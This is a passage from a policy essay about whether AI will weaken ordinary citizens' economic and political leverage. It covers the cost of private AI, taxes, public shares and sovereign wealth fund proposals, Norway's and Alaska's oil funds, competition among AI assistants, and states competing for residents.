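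AI data centers are also buying up the memory that people would need to run private AI on their own devices. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) describes forecasts by IDC, a market research firm. Supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and the number of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Private AI may therefore become available only to people who can afford expensive devices.

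Buterin suggests that friends who can't afford such a computer buy one together and connect to it remotely. Ten people could share a $4,000 machine for $400 each, though the police could then seize all their records in one raid. For hard questions, people could also use a local model to remove private details, then send the question to a more powerful remote model through services that hide who is asking.

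### Attackers can download the same models

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new kinds of attack. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

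Known defenses still work, but only for organizations that use them. A bank can pay a team to install every update, while a village clinic may rely on one part-time technician. Suppose 95% of organizations are well protected and a gang can break into the rest. If it attacks 100 organizations, it would get into about 5. If AI lets it attack 10,000, it would get into about 500, even though its methods are no better.

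A developer can close a criminal's account but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is one reason to value closed models' lead over open ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models are safe and open ones turn out to be dangerous, that lead would leave six months to warn people and prepare.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, makes a similar point about recent advances in cryptography, after which US agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to newer forms of encryption. He thinks some of AI's future discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models weren't far ahead. This complicates Buterin's argument, because encryption is among the best examples of technology that favors defense. But the companies' lead protects the public only if they share what they learn, and until they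 do, it gives them the kind of power Buterin fears.

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, accepts in *America Should Out-Open China* that open AI will help criminals but considers concentrated power more dangerous. It proposes punishing people for what they do with AI instead of controlling everyone's tools in advance. That is reasonable for fraud, where courts can order repayment, but a poor answer to an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions before anyone identified the culprit. Defenders may also be slowest in biology, since a person can download a model in an hour but a country needs years to install air filters in all its schools.

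### Citizens with laptops against states with data centers

Defenders don't always need as much computing power as attackers. Well-designed encryption holds up against an opponent with a thousand times as many computers, and if a proof correctly rules out a flaw in a program, no number of AI agents will find that flaw. But computing power counts for more in lawsuits, propaganda and surveillance. A government with a million AI agents could read every public post in the country. A citizen's laptop can't do anything comparable, and an officer could seize it.

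A leading AI developer's advantage could grow if its better AI helps it improve faster than its rivals. Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that the leader's advantage stays in proportion if everyone's AI grows at the same exponential rate. If two developers have 20 and 10 units of capability and both double them, the ratio is still two to one. But if the leader triples its capability while the other doubles, the ratio becomes three to one.

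Central control may also become more efficient. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to put into words. Drago and Laine rely on this argument when they predict that widely distributed AI can stay competitive. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could overturn Hayek's argument by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and by processing far more of it than human managers can.

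One of their examples is a chain of cafés. Managers who own their cafés have a strong reason to learn what the neighbors like, since they would keep some of the benefit if they left the chain. Headquarters, if it owns the cafés, can coordinate them. Once local knowledge is transferable, and if the cafés are similar, central ownership produces more value whenever:

**coordination gain > (cafés ÷ cafés headquarters can process) × (1 + managers' independence)**

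This is slightly simplified for a large chain. The coordination gain is how many times more valuable an extra bit of effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. Independence measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the value of their effort managers could get without headquarters. The table shows the result for 100 cafés and an independence of 0.2.

| Cafés headquarters can process | Coordination gain that guarantees central ownership is better |
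|---|---|
| 20 | More than 6 times |
| 50 | More than 2.4 times |
| 100 | More than 1.2 times |

As AI lets headquarters keep track of more cafés, even a small gain from coordination is enough to favor large chains. Something similar happened in retail long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell stores when to bake and when to offer free samples. The four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Mergers and the spread of national chains contributed to that rise, so it is only suggestive evidence about AI.

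Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, such as those that involve rare situations, need a response within milliseconds, or legally require a human. They also think the political danger depends less on centralization itself than on whether the people in control are accountable. Still, their argument suggests that decentralization will often cost money and that citizens will have to insist on it.

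Private AI systems could help workers keep leverage. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model, if a café chain's headquarters can't get its managers' knowledge, it is more efficient for the managers to own the cafés. A manager who keeps her notes on customers in her own AI is therefore harder to replace. But headquarters can make handing over the notes a condition of the job, and if she refuses, it may find someone else who agrees. She would need a law or a union contract to protect her right to refuse.

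### What defense needs, and who would pay for it

For defensive technology to protect citizens' leverage, at least four things have to be true:

- Defenders learn about new dangers and install protection before attackers can exploit them.
- Clinics and town councils get protection nearly as good as a bank's.
- Developers keep releasing capable open models, and ordinary people can afford to run them.
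- Governments let people own private AI, and courts protect those who use it.

Companies will pay for some of this. Banks already buy security, and the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program for defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models, because they spread demand for chips among customers too small to design their own. But a company that releases its models to win customers may stop once it has them. Buterin has proposed making companies share their technology, according to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. That would require a government strong enough and willing to force them.

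Clean air and free security software are hard to fund because people can benefit without paying. One of Buterin's answers is quadratic funding, in which a common fund adds to people's donations and favors projects with many donors. In the simplest version, a project's total funding is calculated by adding up the square roots of all its donations and squaring the result. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets only $100. Someone still has to put money into the common fund, and people could cheat by donating from fake accounts. Buterin also reports a common criticism that the method becomes a popularity contest in which essential but obscure software gets nothing.

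Drago and Laine want governments to pay for the biggest projects, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid vaccines. A government has good reason to put air filters in schools, since illness among children and parents costs it money and filters don't threaten its power. It has less reason to pay for tools that hide citizens' messages from its own police. Donations can fund some of these tools, as they do for the encrypted messaging app Signal, but only while enough people have money to spare.

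## Can democratic states capture AI income for their citizens?

People who lose their wages to AI will need money from somewhere else. Governments will too, because they raise much of their revenue by taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that taxes on labor can raise:

**maximum labor tax revenue = labor share ÷ (1 + responsiveness × labor share)**

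Responsiveness measures how much taxed work shrinks when taxes rise. If it is 0.5, these taxes can raise at most 46% of national income when workers earn 60% of that income, but only 18% when workers earn 20%. In the second case, a government would have to get most of its money from AI companies, their owners or their customers.

### Four ways to take a share

| Method | What the public gets | Who decides | How companies could avoid it |
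|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | Part of what AI companies earn after costs | The legislature | Move profits to a low-tax country |
| Token tax | A surcharge when someone pays to use AI | The legislature where the user lives | Underreport use, or make money from ads |
| Public shares | Part of the company, with dividends and votes | Congress or the president at first, then whoever manages the shares | Move abroad, or stay too small to qualify |
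| Windfall pledge | Part of any extraordinarily large profit | The company | Change the promise |

A profit tax does the least harm if it falls on AI rents. Suppose investors will put $100 billion into data centers only if they expect a profit of at least $10 billion, and the data centers make a profit of $15 billion. The rent is the extra $5 billion. A government could take almost all of it and the investment would still have been worth making. A 50% tax on the whole $15 billion would leave investors with $7.5 billion, which is less than their $10 billion minimum, so next time they would invest elsewhere.

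Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits, and the companies stay because the oil is under Norwegian waters. An AI company can move its profits much more easily. It could earn $10 billion from French customers and pay $9 billion of that to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country for the right to use its model, leaving France only $1 billion to tax. There may also be little profit to tax for now. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken in tens of billions of dollars while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money, according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

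Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax because it doesn't depend on profits. AI companies usually bill by the token, and the tax would be a percentage of that bill, such as 10 cents on each dollar. Cloud companies, whose computers run the models, would check the number of tokens. If that failed, the government would charge the average for similar models, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system from the inside. Enforcement works badly when the cloud company and the AI company are the same firm, or when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, so there is no bill.

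To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to final consumers. A household would pay the tax on its chatbot, but an insurer that used AI to process claims would not, so the tax would miss much of the automation that threatens wages. Even if businesses also paid it, the tax would raise little from such automation. Suppose a worker pays $15,000 a year in tax, and an AI system costing $10,000 a year replaces her. A 10% token tax would raise $1,000 a year, and the rate would have to be 150% to make up for her taxes.

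In a windfall pledge, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed such a "windfall clause" in 2020. A company that pledged half of any annual profit above 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion, would owe about $150 billion on a profit of $1.5 trillion. The pledge is easy to make because it costs nothing today, but the company will have the most reason to break it once payment is due. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit got about a quarter of the shares instead.

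### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | What the public would get | Who would control it | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Half the shares of the largest AI companies | Seven commissioners | Introduced on June 18, 2026; lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it, which is very unlikely |
| OpenAI's policy paper | A stake for every citizen in a public wealth fund | Left open | Published in April; by June, OpenAI was choosing researchers to fund |
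| Amodei's essay | Income support or investment accounts if AI permanently reduces the need for workers | Congress | Published in June; Anthropic has promised money to promote its proposals |
| President Trump's deals | Shares in companies such as Intel | Federal agencies | 30 deals worth $27 billion by late July, but no fund |

Sanders's bill is by far the most detailed. According to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it covers companies with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each would owe a one-time tax of half its shares within 90 days. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. The fund would pay out 5% of its value a year, partly as cash to everyone and partly for things like health care and housing.

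The bill has provisions against some ways of avoiding the tax. A company that moved abroad would still owe it if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI services would have to report it to the tax authorities. But the bill can't do much about founders who start their next company in another country, or about investors who won't back a startup if they will lose half their stake when its sales reach $200 million.

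OpenAI's plan is much vaguer. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas exploratory and invites others to change them. They include the public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital gains and on companies' AI earnings. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* says the mechanisms behind the fund are vague. One version of the fund would start with shares donated by AI companies, and industry sources guess that they might give 1% to 5%, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). This would be a windfall pledge that pays out early, but the companies would decide how much to give.

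Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts more weight on taxes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wants governments to start by tracking job losses, paying employers to keep staff, and insuring workers against a fall in wages. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, governments could tax AI companies or raise the capital gains tax to pay for a universal basic income. They could also give everyone an investment account. Anthropic's accompanying framework ties each step to the unemployment rate. It would reserve basic-income payments and new kinds of tax for unprecedented unemployment, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*.

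If states wait for mass unemployment before acting, they avoid costly measures that might turn out to be unnecessary. But workers would then be asking for the largest transfers when a strike could no longer hurt anyone. Unemployment also might not give enough warning. Anthropic says that people could keep their jobs while their pay and security declined, and recommends watching wages and labor's share of income too.

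Trump's approach relies on individual deals. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that his administration took 10% of Intel in exchange for a grant and that the stake is now worth five times what the government paid. In June 2026, Trump said he would discuss "giving back something to the public" with AI executives and that the public would become "very rich". Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support owning shares in AI companies. But *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) points out that the government has no rule directing income from its shares to people who lose work to AI. It also reports that the administration has made little progress on a national fund, which Trump first suggested in February 2025.

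Voters seem to support public ownership of stock in AI companies. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked about a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% among 849 people who read that "a Senator" had proposed the bill, and 64% among another 841 who read that Sanders had. Even among Republicans, 59% supported the version that didn't name him, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

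That support may be shallow. Only 21% strongly supported the anonymous version, and the question didn't mention costs, such as losses to people whose pensions hold the same shares. In a separate poll, Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, nearly every group's first choice was a cash payment from a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents leaned toward ownership instead.

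### What would a dividend be worth?

Sanders values his fund at $7 trillion. If it paid out 4% a year, a little less than the bill requires, it would distribute $280 billion, or about $820 for each of 340 million people. A typical full-time American worker earns a little over $60,000 a year, so the dividend would be worth less than four days' pay.

American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. To replace half of that, the fund would have to pay out $6.5 trillion a year, and at 4% it would need to hold about $162 trillion. That is 23 times the size of Sanders's fund and nearly as much as the total wealth of American households.

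| Fund | Size | Yearly payment per person at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's deals so far | $27 billion | $3 |
| 1% of the AI companies in Sanders's bill | $140 billion | $16 |
| 5% of them | $700 billion | $82 |
| 50% of them | $7 trillion | $820 |
| Enough to replace half of US wages | $162 trillion | $19,100 |

These figures are based on what AI companies are worth today, when most people still have jobs. If AI replaced most workers, the companies might earn much of what employers now pay in wages. If Sanders's fund grew 20% a year after payouts, it would reach $162 trillion in about 17 years. But AI companies could compete so hard that most of the gains reached people as lower prices, leaving little profit to share. Lower prices would help only people who have an income.

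The shares could also lose value. Sanders's summary says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government wouldn't have paid for the shares, but if they lost half their value, the dividend would fall to $410, and a family that had come to rely on it would bear part of the loss.

The fund would also need cash to pay citizens. Fast-growing AI companies tend to reinvest their money instead of paying dividends, so the fund might have to sell 5% of its shares each year to pay out 5% of its value. After ten years, its stake in each company would have shrunk from 50% to about 30%. Larger payouts would shrink the stake faster and leave citizens with less control over the companies.

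### How Norway and Alaska share oil money

Norway's fund is worth more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman, about 19 times what Sanders's fund would be worth per person. The government may spend about 3% of the fund a year, which is roughly what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. The money goes into the national budget for things like hospitals and pensions, not directly to citizens. At 3%, that spending comes to nearly $12,000 per citizen a year.

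The fund buys only foreign assets, so politicians can't use it to rescue a struggling factory in their district. But the 3% limit is a parliamentary guideline, not part of the constitution. Governments may exceed it in a crisis, and some parties have campaigned to spend more. The limit has lasted mainly because voters and most parties support it. The evidence on oil and democracy suggests that Norway's strong institutions, which predate its oil, also helped.

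Alaska sends part of its oil money directly to residents. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in the Permanent Fund, now worth $91 billion. The legislature can't spend the principal, but under a 2018 law it can withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year and divide the money between public services and a dividend for residents. The 2026 dividend is $1,200 a person, which uses only about a fifth of the withdrawal.

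The constitution doesn't protect the dividend itself. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, which cut the payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Since then, the legislature has decided each year how much to pay. The dividend was more than $3,200 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

Alaskans have defended the dividend with their votes. In 1999, about 83% of them rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising bigger payments. In most years he couldn't get the legislature to approve them, partly because Alaska has no income tax and needs the money for schools.

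### Leverage or allowance?

If a government can stop paying a dividend without losing anything, the dividend is just an allowance. Alaska's is more than that because voters can punish a governor who cuts it. But a government that no longer feared voters could withhold the dividend from anyone who joined a protest.

The dividend can still give people some leverage while courts and elections work. If 10,000 tenants each gave $20 of their $820 to a common fund, they would have $200,000 for lawyers. Workers could hold out longer in a strike, and a boycott would cost companies more if people without jobs had money to spend. But someone who lives entirely on the dividend is easier to threaten because she can't risk losing it.

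Citizens would have more control if they could decide how the fund votes its shares. In Sanders's bill, the president nominates the seven commissioners from a list that Congress provides, the Senate confirms them, and no more than four may belong to the same party. The commission must promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's finances. With half the votes, the fund could block a company's decisions but not impose its own. Sanders wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

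This would give the public real power over layoffs or dangerous products, but only indirectly, because citizens would elect politicians, who would choose commissioners, who would vote on the public's behalf. The commission's independence would depend on whether the president could fire its members. Trump has removed members of several independent agencies since 2025. A president who controlled the commission could influence every major AI company in the country.

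If citizens owned shares personally, the income would be harder to take away. A government can reduce a dividend in one budget, but to take away shares, it would have to confiscate them from millions of owners. Amodei's investment accounts come closest to personal ownership. Anthropic notes that similar existing accounts can hold only index funds, and suggests letting them own stakes in AI companies. But account holders may not get to vote, because fund managers usually vote the shares they hold for others. Poor people might also sell their shares. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply to investors who ended up controlling valuable businesses.

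Constitutional protection could help both the fund and its critics. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Some conservatives consider Sanders's bill unconstitutional, and if the courts agreed that its tax was a taking, the government might have to pay $7 trillion for the shares. Once citizens owned shares themselves, the same clause would protect those shares. An amendment guaranteeing the dividend would be safer than an ordinary law, but it would need the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and it would still depend on enforcement.

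### When the owner is also the regulator

A state that owns half of an AI company makes money when the company does. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, see this as the main flaw in the senator's plan. They expect that a government with a large stake in the chipmaker Nvidia would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. It might also weaken safety rules or suppress competitors. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to public ownership because the billionaires expect favorable policies in return. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, similarly objects from the right that the government would have a reason never to let AI companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could find the money elsewhere.

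Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. The example is mixed, since Norway has taxed carbon emissions since 1991 but still opens new oil fields. In a case closer to AI, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which its sovereign wealth fund sells shares in companies in November 2025, partly because ministers feared the fund might have to sell its stakes in large American technology firms.

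Public ownership could also weaken the state's interest in keeping people employed. Suppose an AI system replaces a worker who paid $15,000 a year in tax, and the AI company makes $20,000 from the sale. A state that owns half the company gains $10,000, which makes up for two thirds of the lost tax. If the company made $40,000, the state would be $5,000 better off without the worker. This is how the intelligence curse is supposed to work. A 50% profit tax would have the same effect.

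A government could reduce the problem by paying all the AI income to citizens and taxing them as before. Economists have suggested this for oil states. Officials would still depend on what citizens earn and spend, and citizens would notice how much the government took from them. But a government in need of money could go back to taking the income directly.

Wilkins and Tucker defend public stakes, noting that governments that own part of companies such as Volkswagen have limited the movement of jobs abroad. Sanders and Schneier would rather use separate methods to raise money and to influence the industry. The money would come from taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centers' energy use. To influence the industry, governments would build their own AI models, which private companies would have to match or beat. Switzerland already has one, called Apertus. It performs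 far worse than the best private models, but much more information is available about how it works. That makes it useful to people who want advice from a model they can check, but it puts little pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Countries without AI companies

Most countries have no large AI company to tax or own. Senator Sanders justifies his bill by saying AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity, but the bill would pay only Americans. Sharing the same $280 billion a year among all 8.2 billion people would give each person about $34 a year.

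Token taxes would help other countries more than profit taxes or American shares, because each government could collect them on AI use in its own country. If Kenyans spent $500 million a year on foreign AI services, a 10% tax would raise $50 million, or about $1 per Kenyan. Irwin and colleagues recognize that countries with powerful AI companies might block such taxes. Canada canceled its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Kenya would be much less able to resist such pressure.

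Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition, share AI's benefits with developing countries that join, and coordinate their economic support for workers. His examples mostly concern access, such as faster drug approval, and don't include a right to part of AI companies' profits. A company's windfall pledge could send money to every country, but if the payments stopped, recipients in Kenya, for example, could not object as voters in the company's home country or as shareholders.

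A country can also capture AI income by buying shares in foreign AI companies. Norway has no AI company comparable to Nvidia, but its sovereign wealth fund owns shares in Nvidia and thousands of other foreign companies. Norway could afford them because it had oil revenue to invest.

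## Will competition force AI firms and states to court citizens?

People who own no part of an AI company can still stop using its products, and people who dislike their government can sometimes move away. Optimists expect these options to protect citizens, because a company that spied on its users would lose them to a rival, and a state that let its schools decay would lose families to its neighbors.

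### Leaving and complaining

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a service that gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain, which he called voice. A mother unhappy with her son's school can move him to another or speak up at a board meeting. The board may listen more carefully if it knows she could leave. But if the most demanding parents leave first, the school loses its best critics.

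*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models these ideas as a game between a government and a citizen. Suppose the government raises her taxes by $1,000. She can pay, leave or protest. If protesting isn't too burdensome, the result depends on whether she has somewhere better to go and how much the government would lose if she left.

| | She would rather leave than pay | She has nowhere better to go |
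|---|---|---|
| Losing her would cost the government $5,000 | It drops the tax | She stays and pays |
| Losing her would cost the government $200 | It keeps the tax and she leaves | She stays and pays |

The citizen gets her way in only one of the four cases. AI could take her out of that case even if leaving became no harder, because a government that didn't need her work would lose less if she left.

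East Germany depended so heavily on its workers that it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep them in. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, East Germans could leave again. Crowds protested in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government opened the Wall. If machines had run its factories, the government might never have built the Wall, but it could also have let the protesters leave the country.

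The model leaves out how people come to act together, and having no way out can help them do so. If a city raises the price of water fivefold, residents can't stop using it, so people who have never protested may join in. They still need some way to hurt the government if it refuses to lower the price.

### Do people switch AI assistants?

AI users have alternatives. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT had 46.4% of AI assistant users at the end of May 2026, down from more than half in January (Pearl, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, 2026). Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude had 10.3%, according to a Chinese report on the same data (凤凰网, *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%*, 2026).

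Counting visits instead of people makes ChatGPT look much stronger. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 61 billion of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots that September. The two estimates come from different firms and months, but both could be right, because someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts as a user of both. Many people seem to have tried a rival without giving up ChatGPT.

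Paying customers are less loyal. A study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI found that only 20% to 45% of customers, depending on the company, were still paying a year later, and that switching increased when a company released a major new model (Nordqvist, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, 2026). Some of those who canceled may have kept using a free version. Other card data suggest that Claude's paying customers in the United States grew by about 75% between January and June 2026 (The Next Web, *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned*, 2026).

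CBS News reports that the bank PNC found an average subscription length of seven months and took this as a sign that people find lasting value in the services. But if customers cancel at a steady rate, a seven-month average means only about 16% are still paying after a year. The true share is probably higher, because many subscriptions in a growing market are new, which lowers the average.

Companies have responded to competition mostly by improving what people get for their money. ChatGPT's standard plan still costs $20 a month, as it did when OpenAI launched it in February 2023, but the models are far better and there is now an $8 plan. Prices for software developers have fallen much faster. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell roughly 280-fold in two years, from $20 per million tokens to 7 cents.

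Open-weight models add to this pressure by holding down prices. Any cloud company can run one, so its price stays close to the cost of the computing power. If an open model summarizes a contract for 10 cents, a closed model has to be noticeably better to charge a dollar. Developers can also switch models easily. On OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to many models, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest market share at some point in 2025. Open models gained share there until August of that year and then lost some of it, so low prices alone weren't enough to keep their share growing.

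Users have benefited from this competition. Brynjolfsson's *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates the gains to US users at $172 billion in 2026, well above generative AI's revenue. A company with no rivals could take much of that by raising prices.

### A boycott of ChatGPT

People have also tried to use their power as customers for political ends. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign worried about OpenAI's power and influence. By June 2026, QuitGPT counted 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (Everything-PR, 2026). Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump.

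That is a lot of people for a campaign but a small share of OpenAI's customers. ChatGPT has over a billion monthly users, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026), so the pledges come to less than 0.1% of them. New England Public Media (2026) puts OpenAI's subscribers at about 50 million. If everyone who signed had been paying $20 a month and actually canceled, OpenAI would have lost 1.4% of its subscribers and $14 million a month.

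Ordinary switching is much larger. Even if OpenAI keeps 45% of its customers each year, the top of the range in the card study, more than half stop paying within 12 months. Losing that many customers gives a company a strong reason to improve its product but less reason to change its politics, because a cancellation doesn't show whether the customer disliked a donation or preferred Gemini. ChatGPT's falling share in early 2026 could also reflect either motive.

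Leaving also achieves little if the alternatives have the same fault. Hirschman noticed that competing firms can simply trade unhappy customers. If three assistants all gave employers access to workers' conversations, each might lose a tenth of its users every year and gain as many from the other two. None would have a reason to stop unless users could switch to a fourth company or an open-weight model that didn't give employers access.

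### Which customers matter most

Individual users matter less to a company that earns most of its money from other firms. Anthropic said in 2025 that businesses brought in about 80% of its revenue. OpenAI relies more on individuals, but businesses supplied about 40% of its revenue by early 2026. 凤凰网 reports that Sensor Tower expected individuals to spend over $4.2 billion on AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from $1.83 billion a year earlier.

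Individual customers have more leverage over an AI company when they provide more of its revenue. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue could earn another $500 million by selling employers a tool for spying on their staff, but a tenth of its individual customers would leave in protest. If individuals bring in $8 billion, the company would lose $800 million and should drop the idea. If they bring in $2 billion, it would lose only $200 million, so selling the tool would be profitable.

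Governments are also customers, and they can punish a company for setting conditions, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. Free users have the least to withdraw. They may bring in some advertising money, but they also use computing power the company could sell to someone else.

### Rivals on top of a few suppliers

Competition among AI assistants can hide a lack of competition elsewhere. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips and the small number of companies building leading models. Many apps that look like rivals depend on the same few models. Established companies also control phone operating systems and office software, so a newcomer with a better assistant may struggle to reach users. The three largest assistants account for 89% of the time people spend in assistant apps.

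Market power can leave displaced workers worse off than competition would. Suppose an accountant earns $40,000 and an AI system can do her job for $2,000 in computing costs. If many companies sell such systems, the price falls toward $2,000, and her employer's customers may pay less for accounting. A monopolist could charge $39,000, and the employer would still replace her. She loses her job either way, but under a monopoly she doesn't get the lower prices.

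In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, the monopolist usually charges as much as it can without making firms go back to human workers. If the accountant would now accept $30,000, the monopolist has to charge less than that. A regulatory cap on the price per use might not help much, because the monopolist could raise its fixed fee for access. The model assumes that a country imports its AI and the profits go abroad, so it fits Kenya or Portugal better than the United States.

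### Competing for residents

The economist Charles Tiebout applied a similar idea to towns in 1956. If families can choose among many towns, one may offer good schools and high taxes, and another low taxes and few services. A town that wastes money loses residents, even if nobody attends council meetings.

This works only if a town gains from having more residents, and towns often don't want everyone. Many American suburbs restrict apartment buildings, partly to keep out families who would cost more in schooling than they would pay in tax. The made-up figures below show how AI could make many more people unwanted in the same way.

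| Newcomer | Tax per year | Cost of services per year | Gain to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a job | $40,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| The same engineer after AI takes her job | $3,000 | $15,000 | –$12,000 |
| Retired investor | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Data center | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |

Governments already choose newcomers by what they bring. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, a program funded by a local foundation pays remote workers $10,000 to move there, bringing their salaries with them. In October 2025, China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates who don't yet have a job offer. The United States had just imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers, while offering residency to people who gave the government $1 million. If AI could do the graduates' work, China would have little reason to offer its visa, but governments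 would still have a reason to admit people who bring money.

The United Arab Emirates shows how a state can compete for people without giving most of them much power. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, and the security of their residence roughly matches their bargaining power. Investors and highly skilled professionals can get ten-year visas, while most manual workers may stay only as long as they have a job.

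States also compete for data centers by offering large sums. Virginia's legislative auditors found that a tax exemption for data centers cost about $928 million in fiscal year 2023, and that a typical data center employs around 50 people full-time. Data center owners can get such terms without protesting because they can build in another state. Clark and colleagues argue that this is how powerful groups usually get their way, citing the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family whose motto is "To be, not to be seen" and who reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s.

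So governments that didn't need workers would probably keep competing, but for investors, chips and electricity. They might even be glad when people who cost them money or cause trouble leave. In 1980, Fidel Castro let about 125,000 people leave Cuba by boat, which rid him of many who were unhappy with his rule.

### Rulers need supporters as well as workers

A government may court people because it needs their support, even if it has no use for their work. According to the selectorate theory developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, a ruler must keep enough supporters to stay in office, and the number required affects how the ruler spends money.

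Suppose the ruler of a country of 10 million people has $1 billion to spend. The ruler could spend it on clean water worth $500 to each person, or divide it among supporters. A dictator who needs 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $1 million, which they will value much more than clean water. A president who needs 4 million votes could give each voter only $250, so water is the better choice.

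Unemployed people can still vote, so rival parties would still have to court them. Clark and colleagues count voting for another party as a kind of exit, and for most people it's much easier than emigrating. Competition between parties is therefore a better reason for optimism than competition between countries. But AI could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs. If machines did most of the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler might need only the support of the few hundred people who controlled the machines.

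### When competition punishes generosity

Contrary to the optimists, Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people no longer add to what a country can produce, competition favors whichever country spends least on them and most on machines.

Two imaginary countries illustrate the problem. Each starts with an AI income of 100 and earns 10% a year on whatever it reinvests.

| | Generous country | Frugal country |
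|---|---|---|
| Share of income spent on citizens | 60% | 20% |
| Share reinvested | 40% | 80% |
| Yearly growth | 4% | 8% |
| Income after 20 years | 219 | 466 |
| Spending on citizens in year 20 | 131 | 93 |

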